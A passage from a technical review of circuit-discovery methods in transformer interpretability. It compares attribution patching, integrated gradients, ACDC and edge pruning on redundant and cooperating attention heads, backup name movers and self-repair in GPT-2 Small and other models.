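KL divergence makes the problem worse. Before anything is ablated, the model's divergence from itself is 0, its minimum, so every gradient is 0 and the method cannot rank anything. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific measures.

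### Integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues tried to fix zero gradients by measuring the gradient at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Their version scores an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

$z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, and $z_v$ is the receiver's input. $L$ is now a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference. At each of the $m$ steps, the model runs on a blend of the two prompts. The team found that five steps were enough, so in theory the method takes about five times as much compute as plain attribution patching.

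Suppose that all four heads in the example rise together from 0 to 1 along this path. Halfway along, A and B are each at 0.5, so $A + B$ has already reached 1. The gradient for each is 3 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the average is 1.5. C and D still score 0.5. (With only five steps, A and B would get 1.2 each, because just two of the five points fall in the first half.)

The top two are now A and B, which together score 3.0. This is much better than 1.0 but still short of 3.5, because both heads do the same job. The method splits the credit for that job between them, but it cannot lower the second head's credit once the first is in the circuit.

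A backup that is dormant in the intact model can still score zero. Suppose that B now writes $s(1 - A)$, where $s$ is the strength of the signal it responds to, so that A suppresses it. Along the path, $s$ and A rise together from 0 to 1, while B's output rises from 0 to 0.25 halfway and returns to 0 at the end. B scores zero because the formula multiplies the average gradient by the difference between B's outputs at the two endpoints, which is 0. The path also never reaches the state in which B would matter most, with $s$ at full strength and A off.

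Hanna and colleagues compared the two gradient methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. On every task, integrated gradients gave circuits at least as faithful as the plain method's. On the task of naming a capital's country, their normalised faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher. Integrated gradients did not help on IOI when the measure was logit difference. Both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from exact single-edge ablations quickly passed 0.8.

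### Ranking error and approximation error

Gradient methods can fail because the gradient misestimates the effect of an ablation, or because the effect of a single ablation is the wrong thing to measure. Heads A and B illustrate only the second problem. Their gradients are 0, and the exact effect of ablating either one alone is also 0, so the estimate is correct, but the resulting circuit is still bad.

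Saturated attention is enough to cause the first error. If a head divides its attention between two positions and puts a weight of 0.99 on one of them, that position's match score must be about 4.6 higher than the other's, because $1/(1 + e^{-4.6}) \approx 0.99$. An ablation that makes the two scores equal would lower the weight to 0.5, a fall of 0.49. But the gradient of the weight $p$ with respect to the score difference is $p(1 - p)$, or 0.0099 here, so the linear estimate is a fall of only 0.046, less than a tenth of the true figure. Exact ablation would give the right answer, and so would integrated gradients with enough steps.

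The estimate can also be too large. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects in a small attention-only model that completes Python docstrings. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large on average. For the most extreme edges, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect.

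Integrated gradients correct saturation by coming closer to the exact effect, but they help A and B by moving away from it, to a score of 1.5 points, halfway between the noising score of 0 and the denoising score of 3. This may partly explain why integrated gradients found more faithful circuits in Hanna and colleagues' experiments even though their estimation error was not consistently smaller.

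Syed and colleagues suggest running attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which improved on attribution patching alone in the docstring model. The second pass can remove edges whose importance the gradient overestimated, but it cannot restore A and B if the first pass has already cut them both.

### Learned masks

In the edge pruning method of Bhaskar and colleagues, each edge has a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and the input to node $i$ is

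$$\sum_j z_{ji} y_j + (1 - z_{ji}) \tilde{y}_j$$

where $y_j$ is the sender's output in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the corrupted prompt. This is the usual formula for running a circuit on its own, except that an edge can now be partly in the circuit. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent changes only the masks.

The loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty for missing the sparsity target, $\lambda_1(t - s) + \lambda_2(t - s)^2$, where $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ the target. On GPT-2 Small, $t$ rises from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, and the two $\lambda$ weights adjust during training to keep pushing $s$ toward $t$. At the end, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1, using a cut-off that preserves the average mask value.

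With a budget of two edges, the best solution to the four-head example keeps one of A and B and one of C and D. Masks of 0.5 on all four heads would score the same before rounding, since $A + B$ would still reach 1. Edge pruning discourages such even splits by adding randomness to the masks during training, in a way that often produces exact zeros and ones. If each mask were a coin flip, at least one of A and B would be on only three quarters of the time, and the average score would be 2.75, compared with 3.5 for always keeping one head from each pair. Which head is kept depends on the masks' starting values and on chance, and the other is missing from the finished circuit.

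We repeat the exercise for cooperating heads by replacing the first term of the score with $3AB$. The table lists the heads each procedure keeps and the score of the resulting circuit.

| Procedure | A and B redundant | A and B cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, threshold 0.6 | A: 3.0 | A and B: 3.0 |
| Attribution patching, top two | C and D: 1.0 | A and B: 3.0 |
| Integrated gradients, top two | A and B: 3.0 | A and B: 3.0 |
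| Learned masks, budget of two | one of A and B, one of C and D: 3.5 | A and B: 3.0 |

Each procedure can lose cooperating heads, even though they look safe here. If ACDC's threshold is above 3, it removes the first head of the pair and then the second, which no longer has any effect. With learned masks, the gradient for A's mask is 3 times the value of B's mask, so if B's mask falls below one sixth during training, A's gradient drops below C's, which is 0.5. A's and B's masks can then keep lowering each other's gradients until both heads are pruned, leaving C and D in the circuit.

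Chen and colleagues found few AND edges in edge pruning's circuits, about as few as OR edges, whereas ACDC's circuits had nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. Their explanation is that an edge in a two-edge AND relation gets credit for only half of the relation's effect. In the example, though, removing either edge from the intact model loses all 3 points, so the shrinking gradient seems a more likely cause. No one has tested either explanation directly.

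On real tasks, learned masks usually give the most faithful circuits of the three families. Bhaskar and colleagues compared them on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, at 96.6% edge sparsity in GPT-2 Small. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence, where lower is better and choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69.

| Procedure | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
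|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Attribution patching did not improve with 500 times as many prompts, which suggests a systematic error in its scores rather than noise. Edge pruning has an advantage in this comparison because it directly minimises the quantity in the table, but it needs more memory. For CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small, each run used 32 high-end GPUs for around 35 hours.

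A faithful circuit can still lack the redundant heads. A circuit of A and C scores 3.5. Removing A lowers this circuit's score by 3 points but doesn't change the full model's score. Bhaskar and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they ablated single edges in both the circuit and the model. Some ablations had no effect on the model but a small effect on the circuit, and they suggest missing backups as one possible reason.

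### What high sparsity adds

Light pruning can hide all of these problems. In the four-head example, pruning by noising scores does no damage until it has removed both A and B, so a researcher who stopped at 25% sparsity by heads would have no reason to suspect the ranking.

How a method divides credit matters more as the cut gets heavier. Suppose seven redundant heads, instead of two, share the 3 points. Integrated gradients give each head $3/7$, or about 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 of C or D. A top-two cut therefore keeps C and D and scores 1.0, as it did when plain gradients ranked the original pair. Seven cooperating heads would also get 0.43 each, and removing any one of them would lose all 3 points.

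Pruning edges divides the credit further, among each head's edges. A head in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has 198 incoming edges (66 each for its query, key and value) and 224 outgoing ones. At 98.8% sparsity, the circuit has about 390 edges, fewer than this head has in the full model. If a head contributes 2 points through 40 outgoing edges, each edge contributes about 0.05. A cut-off of 0.1 would remove all 40 edges but keep another head that contributes only 0.3 points through a single edge.

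A head drops out of the circuit when it loses its last incoming or outgoing edge, because it then either receives only corrupted inputs and has nothing to contribute, or has nowhere to send its output. Hanna and colleagues remove such heads, which can leave other heads without inputs or outputs, and repeat until every remaining head has both. On subject-verb agreement, attribution patching selected so many heads without incoming edges that its circuits of 100 and 200 edges ended up empty, and a selection of 1,000 edges shrank to 807.

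Plain attribution patching is prone to losing jointly important heads because all the edges into the same input of a head share one gradient. If the model's output is insensitive to small changes in that input, every edge into it scores zero, no matter how much information the edge carries. On subject-verb agreement, the method also underrated the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which was essential for a faithful circuit.

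In edge pruning, a head can lose all its outgoing edges at once. Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node, and an edge survives only if both its own mask and its sender's mask are on. This speeds up the removal of unimportant heads, but also makes it easy to delete a whole head whose job another head can do.

### Which relations each procedure recovers

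Chen and colleagues worked out which of the three relations each family can find, and checked the results on a one-layer toy model with two heads. "One" in the table means the procedure finds only one member of a pair. The last two columns show whether the procedure can achieve the best possible faithfulness and completeness. Chen and colleagues test completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model, which should destroy the behaviour.

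| Procedure | Run with | AND | OR | ADDER | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy removal | noising | all | one | all | yes | no |
| Gradient ranking | noising | all | none | all | no | no |
| Learned masks | noising | all | one | all | yes | no |
| Greedy removal | denoising | one | all | all | no | yes |
| Gradient ranking | denoising | none | all | all | no | no |
| Learned masks | denoising | one | all | all | no | yes |

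In the noising rows, which are the relevant ones for most published circuits, none of the three procedures finds a complete OR relation. Gradient ranking does worst because it scores each edge with every other edge still on, whereas greedy removal and learned masks detect the effect of removing the last remaining member.

The table describes clean relations, but real pairs are messier, as the shortage of AND edges in edge pruning's circuits suggests. The gradient rows refer to plain attribution patching. Integrated gradients give members of an OR relation some credit, as the four-head example shows, so "none" would be inaccurate for that method.

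### How much circuits vary between runs

If a procedure keeps an arbitrary member of each redundant set, repeated runs should produce different circuits. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and calculated the average number of edges that differed between pairs of circuits. They then subtracted the same average for circuits extracted by combining noising with denoising, which should contain every member of an OR relation. The table gives the result for IOI in GPT-2 Small.

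| Edges in circuit | ACDC | Attribution patching | Edge pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 200 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 18.1 |
| 500 | 14.7 | 1.8 | 44.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 2,000 | 49.5 | 7.9 | 195.3 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

These are differences between two averages, so 0.6 does not mean that attribution patching's circuits differed by less than one edge. The three methods ranked in the same order on Greater-Than and on a grammatical agreement task. Attribution patching varies least, but only because it tends to miss the same redundant edges every time, so its circuits can be consistent and still incomplete.

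Chen and colleagues say the variation grows with the number of edges because larger circuits include more OR relations. Relative to circuit size, however, it hardly grows. For edge pruning on IOI, the excess is between 8% and 10% of the edge count at every size, and for ACDC it is between 2% and 3.5%.

The edge pruning figures may also overstate the role of OR relations, because the combined version averages the masks from two separate training runs, and averaging would reduce random variation even in a model with no redundancy. The experiment had no control that averaged two noising runs.

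Bhaskar and colleagues measured edge pruning's variation more simply, by running it with 12 seeds on each of three tasks. Sparsity and faithfulness barely changed between seeds, but for any two circuits on the same task, shared edges typically made up only 50% to 70% of the two circuits' combined edges. For circuits of equal size, that means between about a sixth and a third of each circuit's edges were missing from the other. Some of those edges may be interchangeable and others may not matter, but overlap alone doesn't show which are which.

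## Redundant heads: backups that act when others are removed

Ablating heads together can show which ones are interchangeable, while comparing circuits from repeated runs does not. The best-documented interchangeable heads are the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, which Wang and colleagues came across while checking their IOI circuit for gaps.

### How the backup name movers came to light

The team had already found three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). Each role in the circuit had several heads, so they might have missed other name movers. To find out, they mean-ablated all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. It should have collapsed if no other head could supply the name.

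They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits, this time on the ablated model. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. Of the two negative name movers, 10.7 now raised the logit difference, and the other lowered it less than before. The backups are the eight heads that passed the team's cut-off in this second search and had no other role in the circuit.

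The backup heads behave in different ways. In the intact model, heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 favors "John", which fits its negative effect in the intact model. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", but Wang and colleagues describe it in one place as copying that name and in another as writing negatively.

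At least two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be backups in the strict sense. Heads in a layer run in parallel on the same input, so ablating 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 cannot change the input or output of 9.0 and 9.7. It can only change how later components process that output. This would explain why Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw almost no change in the effect of 9.0.

### Measuring the hand-off

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with zero ablation and prompts from a single template. The fall already mentioned, from 2.57 to 2.29, is 11%, compared with 5% in the original experiment, which used a different ablation and different prompts. They also measured direct contributions, the part of the logit difference that a head's output supplies without passing through any later component. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed.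 It grew step by step as the team removed more name movers, while the contribution of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each alone, so almost half of the joint effect comes from the interaction between them.

A rise in direct contribution doesn't prove that the backups are what keeps the score up, because other components change at the same time. Gong and colleagues tested this by freezing the backups:

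1. Run the intact model and record the output of each backup head.
2. Ablate the three name movers, but overwrite each backup's output with the recorded one.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of a run in which the backups were free to respond.

Freezing the backups is milder than ablating them, because they still supply everything they supply in the intact model and lose only their response to the missing name movers. With the backups frozen, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57 (± 0.09), to roughly 1.7. Removing the name movers therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.28 when the backups can respond and by about 0.85 when they can't, so their response offsets around two thirds of the damage.

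The 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, possibly because later heads also react to the freezing. The result is also less clear-cut because freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with a spread of 0.37, so some random sets must have caused about as large a drop as the backups did.

Freezing the eight heads whose direct contribution rose most caused a much larger drop, 1.62. That set repeatedly included head 10.7, a negative name mover rather than a backup. Much of the repair must therefore come from heads outside the documented backup group.

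### Heads that lose their target

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. Suppose the prompt is "All's fair in love and". The head acts in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that a word from the prompt will come next, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 picks up this prediction at the current position and attends back to the earlier "love".
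3. It writes to the output in a way that lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the team deleted everything else the head does. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's direct effect entirely. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's behaviour.

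In the IOI task, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, which leads the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, to attend to "Mary" and lower its score. When the name movers are removed, there is much less of a prediction to suppress, so both heads lower the score by less. Part of the apparent repair therefore comes from this weaker suppression, not from other heads taking over the name movers' job.

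McDougall and colleagues calculated how large this part is. For every component $c$ after the name movers, they compared its direct contribution before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. Its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all the later components. The two negative heads account for 39%. The other 61% is the net change in everything else, including the backups, and some components may have changed in the wrong direction.

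When the name movers write a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. The team derived this from the model's weights, by combining the matrices that produce a name mover's output with those that produce a later head's queries and keys. So in the intact model, the name movers reduce the backups' attention to "Mary". When the name movers are removed, the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy the name.

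It is unclear which part of the name movers' output the backups respond to. The team tested the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "Mary", which the negative heads partly rely on. When they removed this direction from the signal reaching the backups' queries, most of the backups' contributions hardly changed.

The negative heads are also partly redundant with each other. When 10.7 suppresses a word, it leaves less for 11.10 to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. Up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss passes through 11.10. Ablating 10.7 alone can therefore understate what it does, just as ablating one name mover does.

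### Repair by rescaling

Some repair happens without any head or MLP changing its output. Before GPT-2 converts the residual stream into logits, LayerNorm divides the stream by a scaling factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, because the head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

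Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the size of this effect for a head whose output goes straight to the logits:

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, "logit" is the original score of the correct token, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that score. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is then +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale offsets nearly two fifths of the loss.

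The effect is smaller for a logit difference, since the factor multiplies the gap between two scores. On an IOI prompt with a gap of 3.56, the same 2% adds about 0.07.

The type of ablation also matters. Rushing and Nanda tested one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99% with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping. No later component in that model could have responded, so the change in scale must have caused the increase.

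Across several models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as only a rough indication. It covers just the 2% of tokens where each head matters most, and they limited each token's value to between 0% and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

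Rescaling seems to play a minor part when backup heads take over from name movers in the IOI circuit. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors at their values from the intact model, removing the name movers still increased the backups' ablation effects by about 80% as much as when the factors could change.

### Repair by MLP erasure

MLPs can cancel part of what an earlier head writes, which is known as erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 point to a token's score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1. The other 0.7 counts as repair. The arithmetic is the same in copy suppression, except that an attention head does the subtracting.

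Rushing and Nanda traced much of this repair to small numbers of neurons. They ablated one late head in Llama-7B and examined the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for 10% of the head's direct effect.

Different neurons compensate for a removed head on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to this repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. This makes it hard to add a fixed set of repairing neurons to a circuit.

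Rushing and Nanda decided against giving an overall figure for the share of repair that comes from erasure. The largest contributions can add up to more than the whole repair, because small changes in many other neurons partly offset them. Small changes to the experiment could also have altered the figure a lot.

### How far self-repair extends

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported evidence of backup behavior outside the IOI task and called it the Hydra effect. According to Rushing and Nanda, they ablated whole layers on a dataset of factual statements and found that later layers compensated. They also identified MLP erasure as one of the causes.

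Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text, in models including GPT-2 Small and Medium, several Pythia models and Llama-7B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of these models show some self-repair, but it is incomplete on average, so ablating such a head still lowers the score a little. The amount of repair also varies widely between tokens. For the same head, it may be close to zero on one token and larger than the original effect on another, in which case removing the head improves the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on many tokens, but these effects barely predicted how much the score would change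 if the head were removed.

Rushing and Nanda reach a fairly reassuring conclusion for circuit work. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their importance shouldn't change which ones look important, and only borderline components are at risk. They add that repair may be complete on narrow tasks, where this argument fails. Circuit researchers mostly study narrow tasks, and name mover 9.6 is an example of the risk, because removing it raises the logit difference on IOI.

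Their measure covers only direct effects on the output. Most of the IOI circuit works indirectly, by feeding into later heads, so the measure provides little evidence about redundancy there. They mention that previous token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, but call the evidence anecdotal.

Redundancy also doesn't require self-repair. In the four-head example, A and B are both always on, so freezing B at its intact output would have no effect. The freezing test therefore detects backups that respond to another head's removal, but not redundant heads that were already active.

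### Why models have backups

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which would reward a model for coping with missing parts. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Self-repair more generally also occurs in Pythia.

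Another possibility is what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, several heads can perform the same task, and each layer adjusts the prediction so far to improve it. The first capable head performs the task and writes a signal that it is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. If that head is missing, the signal that the task is needed remains, and it activates a later head.

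Two observations about the IOI heads support this. On more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes move names without any ablation, so "backup" describes only their role on IOI prompts. They also start moving names on IOI prompts if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This is a drastic intervention, since it amounts to zero-ablating every head and MLP in between.

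Rushing and Nanda are cautious about the hypothesis because models also contain specialised circuits that seem to have no such backups. They also warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into states it never reaches on real text. Rescaling is an example, since it follows from how LayerNorm works whether or not training favoured backups.

### Redundant heads that score too high

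Redundancy doesn't always lead to a low score. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to sort or reverse lists of numbers. Each had four layers of four heads, plus four MLPs. Ye trained them on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven, counting an answer as correct only if the whole list was right.

Ye ranked components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to some of their weights, and compared this ranking with one based on mean-ablating each component alone. The average rank correlation was 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting, where it was −0.18 in one of the ten trained models.

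Most of the components that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation were heads in the first two layers. Ablating one of these components alone lowered sorting accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage the individual results predict.

That ratio is misleading because it divides the joint drop by the average single drop rather than by the sum of the single drops. Ye does not state how many components each joint ablation removed, but a separate tally lists 35 overrated heads across the ten models, an average of 3.5 per model. If each joint ablation removed that many, the sum would be about 11 points and the ratio about 4, still well above what independent heads would give.

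The results also varied a lot between models. In two of them, ablating the heads together reduced accuracy to zero. In another, ablating one head at a time lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by only 14, which is less than the sum of the single drops for any group of two or more heads.

Part of the excess may come from how Ye measured accuracy. A model can lose some confidence in each number without getting any of them wrong, so the first ablation may not lower accuracy, while the next may cause errors in many lists. The joint drop would then be larger than the sum of the separate drops even if the heads did different jobs.

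Ye's gradient score overrates redundant heads here, whereas attribution patching gives them low scores, because the two methods measure different things. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a particular ablation, while Ye's score is the overall size of the gradient with respect to a head's weights. This score can be large if any small change to those weights would affect the loss, even when replacing the head's output with its average would not.

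A head's layer also affects Ye's score. On the sorting task, the average gradient was 3.3 times as large in the second layer as in the last, so early heads tend to rank highly whether or not they are redundant.

It is also debatable whether the gradient overrated these heads, because Ye judges its ranking against single ablations, which understate the importance of redundant heads. In a separate test on sorting, removing the two most overrated components caused an average drop of 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated ones. On reversal, the drops were 10.1 points for the overrated components and 36.4 for the underrated ones. Pruning by gradient size would therefore have kept the more important pair on sorting and deleted it on reversal.

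## Cooperating heads: the S-inhibition case

Cooperating heads should be easier to keep than redundant ones, because removing one disables the whole group, so a score based on noising should flag every member. The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 Small (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) seem to be an exception. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that attribution patching alone lost some of these heads at high sparsity, which they explained by the heads' cooperation. Their two-stage method kept all four.

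### A loose first cut, then edge pruning

The method combines two existing algorithms:

1. Score every edge by attribution patching, ignoring the sign.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring edges, with a threshold low enough to leave doubtful edges in.
3. Rescale the scores to run from −1 to 1, and use them to set the starting values of the masks.
4. Run edge pruning on the remaining edges until the circuit reaches the target sparsity.

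The rescaled scores set the starting value of log α, a trainable number that controls how often a mask is on during training. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) uses masks of the same general type. With its settings, the chance that a mask is above zero is about $\sigma(\log \alpha + 1.58)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Gu and colleagues don't state how they turn a score into log α. If they used the rescaled score directly, these settings would give the top edge a 93% chance of starting at least partly on, and the bottom edge 64%. Training can overturn a gap of that size, but a low-scoring edge that survives the first cut still starts at a disadvantage, so the attribution scores have some influence on the second stage.

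Gu and colleagues trained on 200 IOI prompts, validated on another 200 and tested on 36,084. Each method removed about 94% of the edges, leaving roughly 1,950.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

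The hybrid took 46% less time than edge pruning and came close to it on every measure. The accuracy column is hard to interpret, because Gu and colleagues say only that they used Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit as a reference. They also don't separate the two possible sources of the speed-up, the smaller pool of edges and the better starting values.

The evidence about S-inhibition heads comes from a single figure comparing circuits, in which attribution patching misses some of the four heads and the hybrid keeps them all. Gu and colleagues do not discuss in the text whether edge pruning alone also keeps them. If it does, the hybrid's advantage over edge pruning is speed, and the loose first cut merely avoids removing heads the circuit needs. They acknowledge that they did not tune the threshold, that results may vary between training sets, and that they tested only one task on one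 model.

### Why cooperation is a poor explanation

Gu and colleagues argue that each S-inhibition head looks unimportant alone because it works together with other heads. That would be true of denoising, but attribution patching estimates the effect of noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the noising effects exactly, and head 8.6 had the largest of all 144 heads, at 1.21.

Attribution patching calculates each edge's score once, on the intact model, so higher sparsity does not lower the scores but only raises the threshold an edge must meet to be kept.

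Gu and colleagues also give a different account of what these heads do. They say the heads stop the name movers from picking the subject because it is close to the verb. In Wang and colleagues' account, earlier heads detect that the subject's name occurs twice, and the S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name movers.

On this account, the S-inhibition heads cooperate with the heads before and after them, but not necessarily with each other. All four do a similar job for the same later heads, which usually produces redundancy.

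### Redundancy among the four heads

If the four heads can replace each other, ablating one would do little, so a noising score would miss that head. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) collected data that can test this in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They took ten heads from the IOI circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, duplicate token head 3.0 and previous token head 4.11. They then ran the model with each of the 1,024 possible subsets switched on and the rest of the ten mean-ablated. They used 30 prompts per run and repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts.

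Let $F(C)$ be the logit difference when the heads in $C$ are on. The gain from restoring head $i$ is $F(C \cup \{i\}) - F(C)$, which depends on which other heads are on. The table gives the gain for each S-inhibition head in its worst setting, with the other nine heads off, and in its best setting.

| Head | Smallest gain | Gain with the other nine off | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.652 |
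| 7.9 | 0.366 | 0.457 | 1.130 |
| 8.6 | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 |
| 8.10 | 0.274 | 0.422 | 1.270 |

The settings behind the "smallest gain" column include the intact model, with all the other heads on. Ablating 8.6 alone must therefore lower performance by at least 0.320 on these prompts, and ablating 7.3 alone by at least 0.135. So none of the four has a complete substitute among the other nine heads. By contrast, name mover 9.6 has a smallest gain of −1.214, so the model does much better without it in at least one setting.

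Each S-inhibition head gains far more in its best setting than with the other nine heads off, so these heads cooperate with others in the group. Aghilar and colleagues call the gain with the other nine off the activation patching score, and conclude that patching barely detects some heads, including 4.11. But this score is closer to denoising than to noising, which most circuit-finding methods use. Head 4.11 ranks seventh in the whole model by Vaidyanathan and colleagues' noising scores.

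To find out which heads work together, Aghilar and colleagues also calculated an interaction for each pair:

$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = F(C \cup \{i,j\}) - F(C \cup \{i\}) - F(C \cup \{j\}) + F(C)$$

A positive value means synergy, where the two heads add more together than they do separately, and a negative value means redundancy. When all the other heads are on, this value equals the cross-component interaction described earlier with its sign reversed.

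With ten heads, each pair has 256 possible settings for the other eight. The team took the largest positive value over these settings as the pair's synergy, and the size of the most negative value as its redundancy. A pair can therefore have both if the two heads help each other in one setting and duplicate each other in another.

Keeping the two numbers separate avoids a problem with scores that give each pair a single signed number. Aghilar and colleagues prove that the problem arises for a three-way XOR, where the output is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1. Knowing only one or two inputs gives no information about the output. Some standard pair scores are zero here, and others are plus or minus a quarter depending on the inputs, so neither kind shows that all three inputs work together.

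The team later extended the analysis to 26 heads. Their list differs from Wang and colleagues' circuit in three heads, and it classifies head 10.10 as a name mover. The table gives the average synergy and redundancy, in that order, for each kind of pair.

| Pair | Ten heads | 26 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 / 0.039 | 0.148 / 0.158 |
| S-inhibition and induction | 0.383 / 0.003 | 0.475 / 0.045 |
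| S-inhibition and duplicate token | 0.266 / 0.000 | 0.204 / 0.146 |
| S-inhibition and previous token | 0.132 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.029 |
| S-inhibition and name mover | 0.203 / 0.166 | 0.419 / 0.110 |
| Induction and duplicate token | 0.000 / 0.226 | 0.198 / 0.244 |

Synergy is clearest between S-inhibition and induction heads, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a different ablation and found that the interaction had the same sign for every pair of an S-inhibition head and an earlier circuit head.

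The results within the S-inhibition group are less clear. Synergy is five times as large as redundancy in Aghilar and colleagues' ten-head figures, and the two are about even in the 26-head figures. This conflicts with their statement, made in several places, that pairs with the same role are mostly redundant. A maximum taken over so many settings will also pick up some noise.

One of their headline results has a similar problem. They name heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with a net value of 0.193. But head 5.5 forms only four pairs with S-inhibition heads, and those average 0.38, so at least one must be 0.38 or higher. The role averages are safer to use than the result for this pair.

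Overlap between the four heads may lower their noising scores somewhat, but it can't hide them. The 26-head results are weaker evidence, because 67 million subsets are too many to test, so the true smallest gains may be lower than those reported. The smallest gain found for each of the four heads was still positive, though for 8.6 it was only 0.016. Head 8.6 gains almost the same amount (0.017) with all 25 others off, so it helps about the least when it is alone, as we would expect of a cooperating head.

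### Credit spread over many edges

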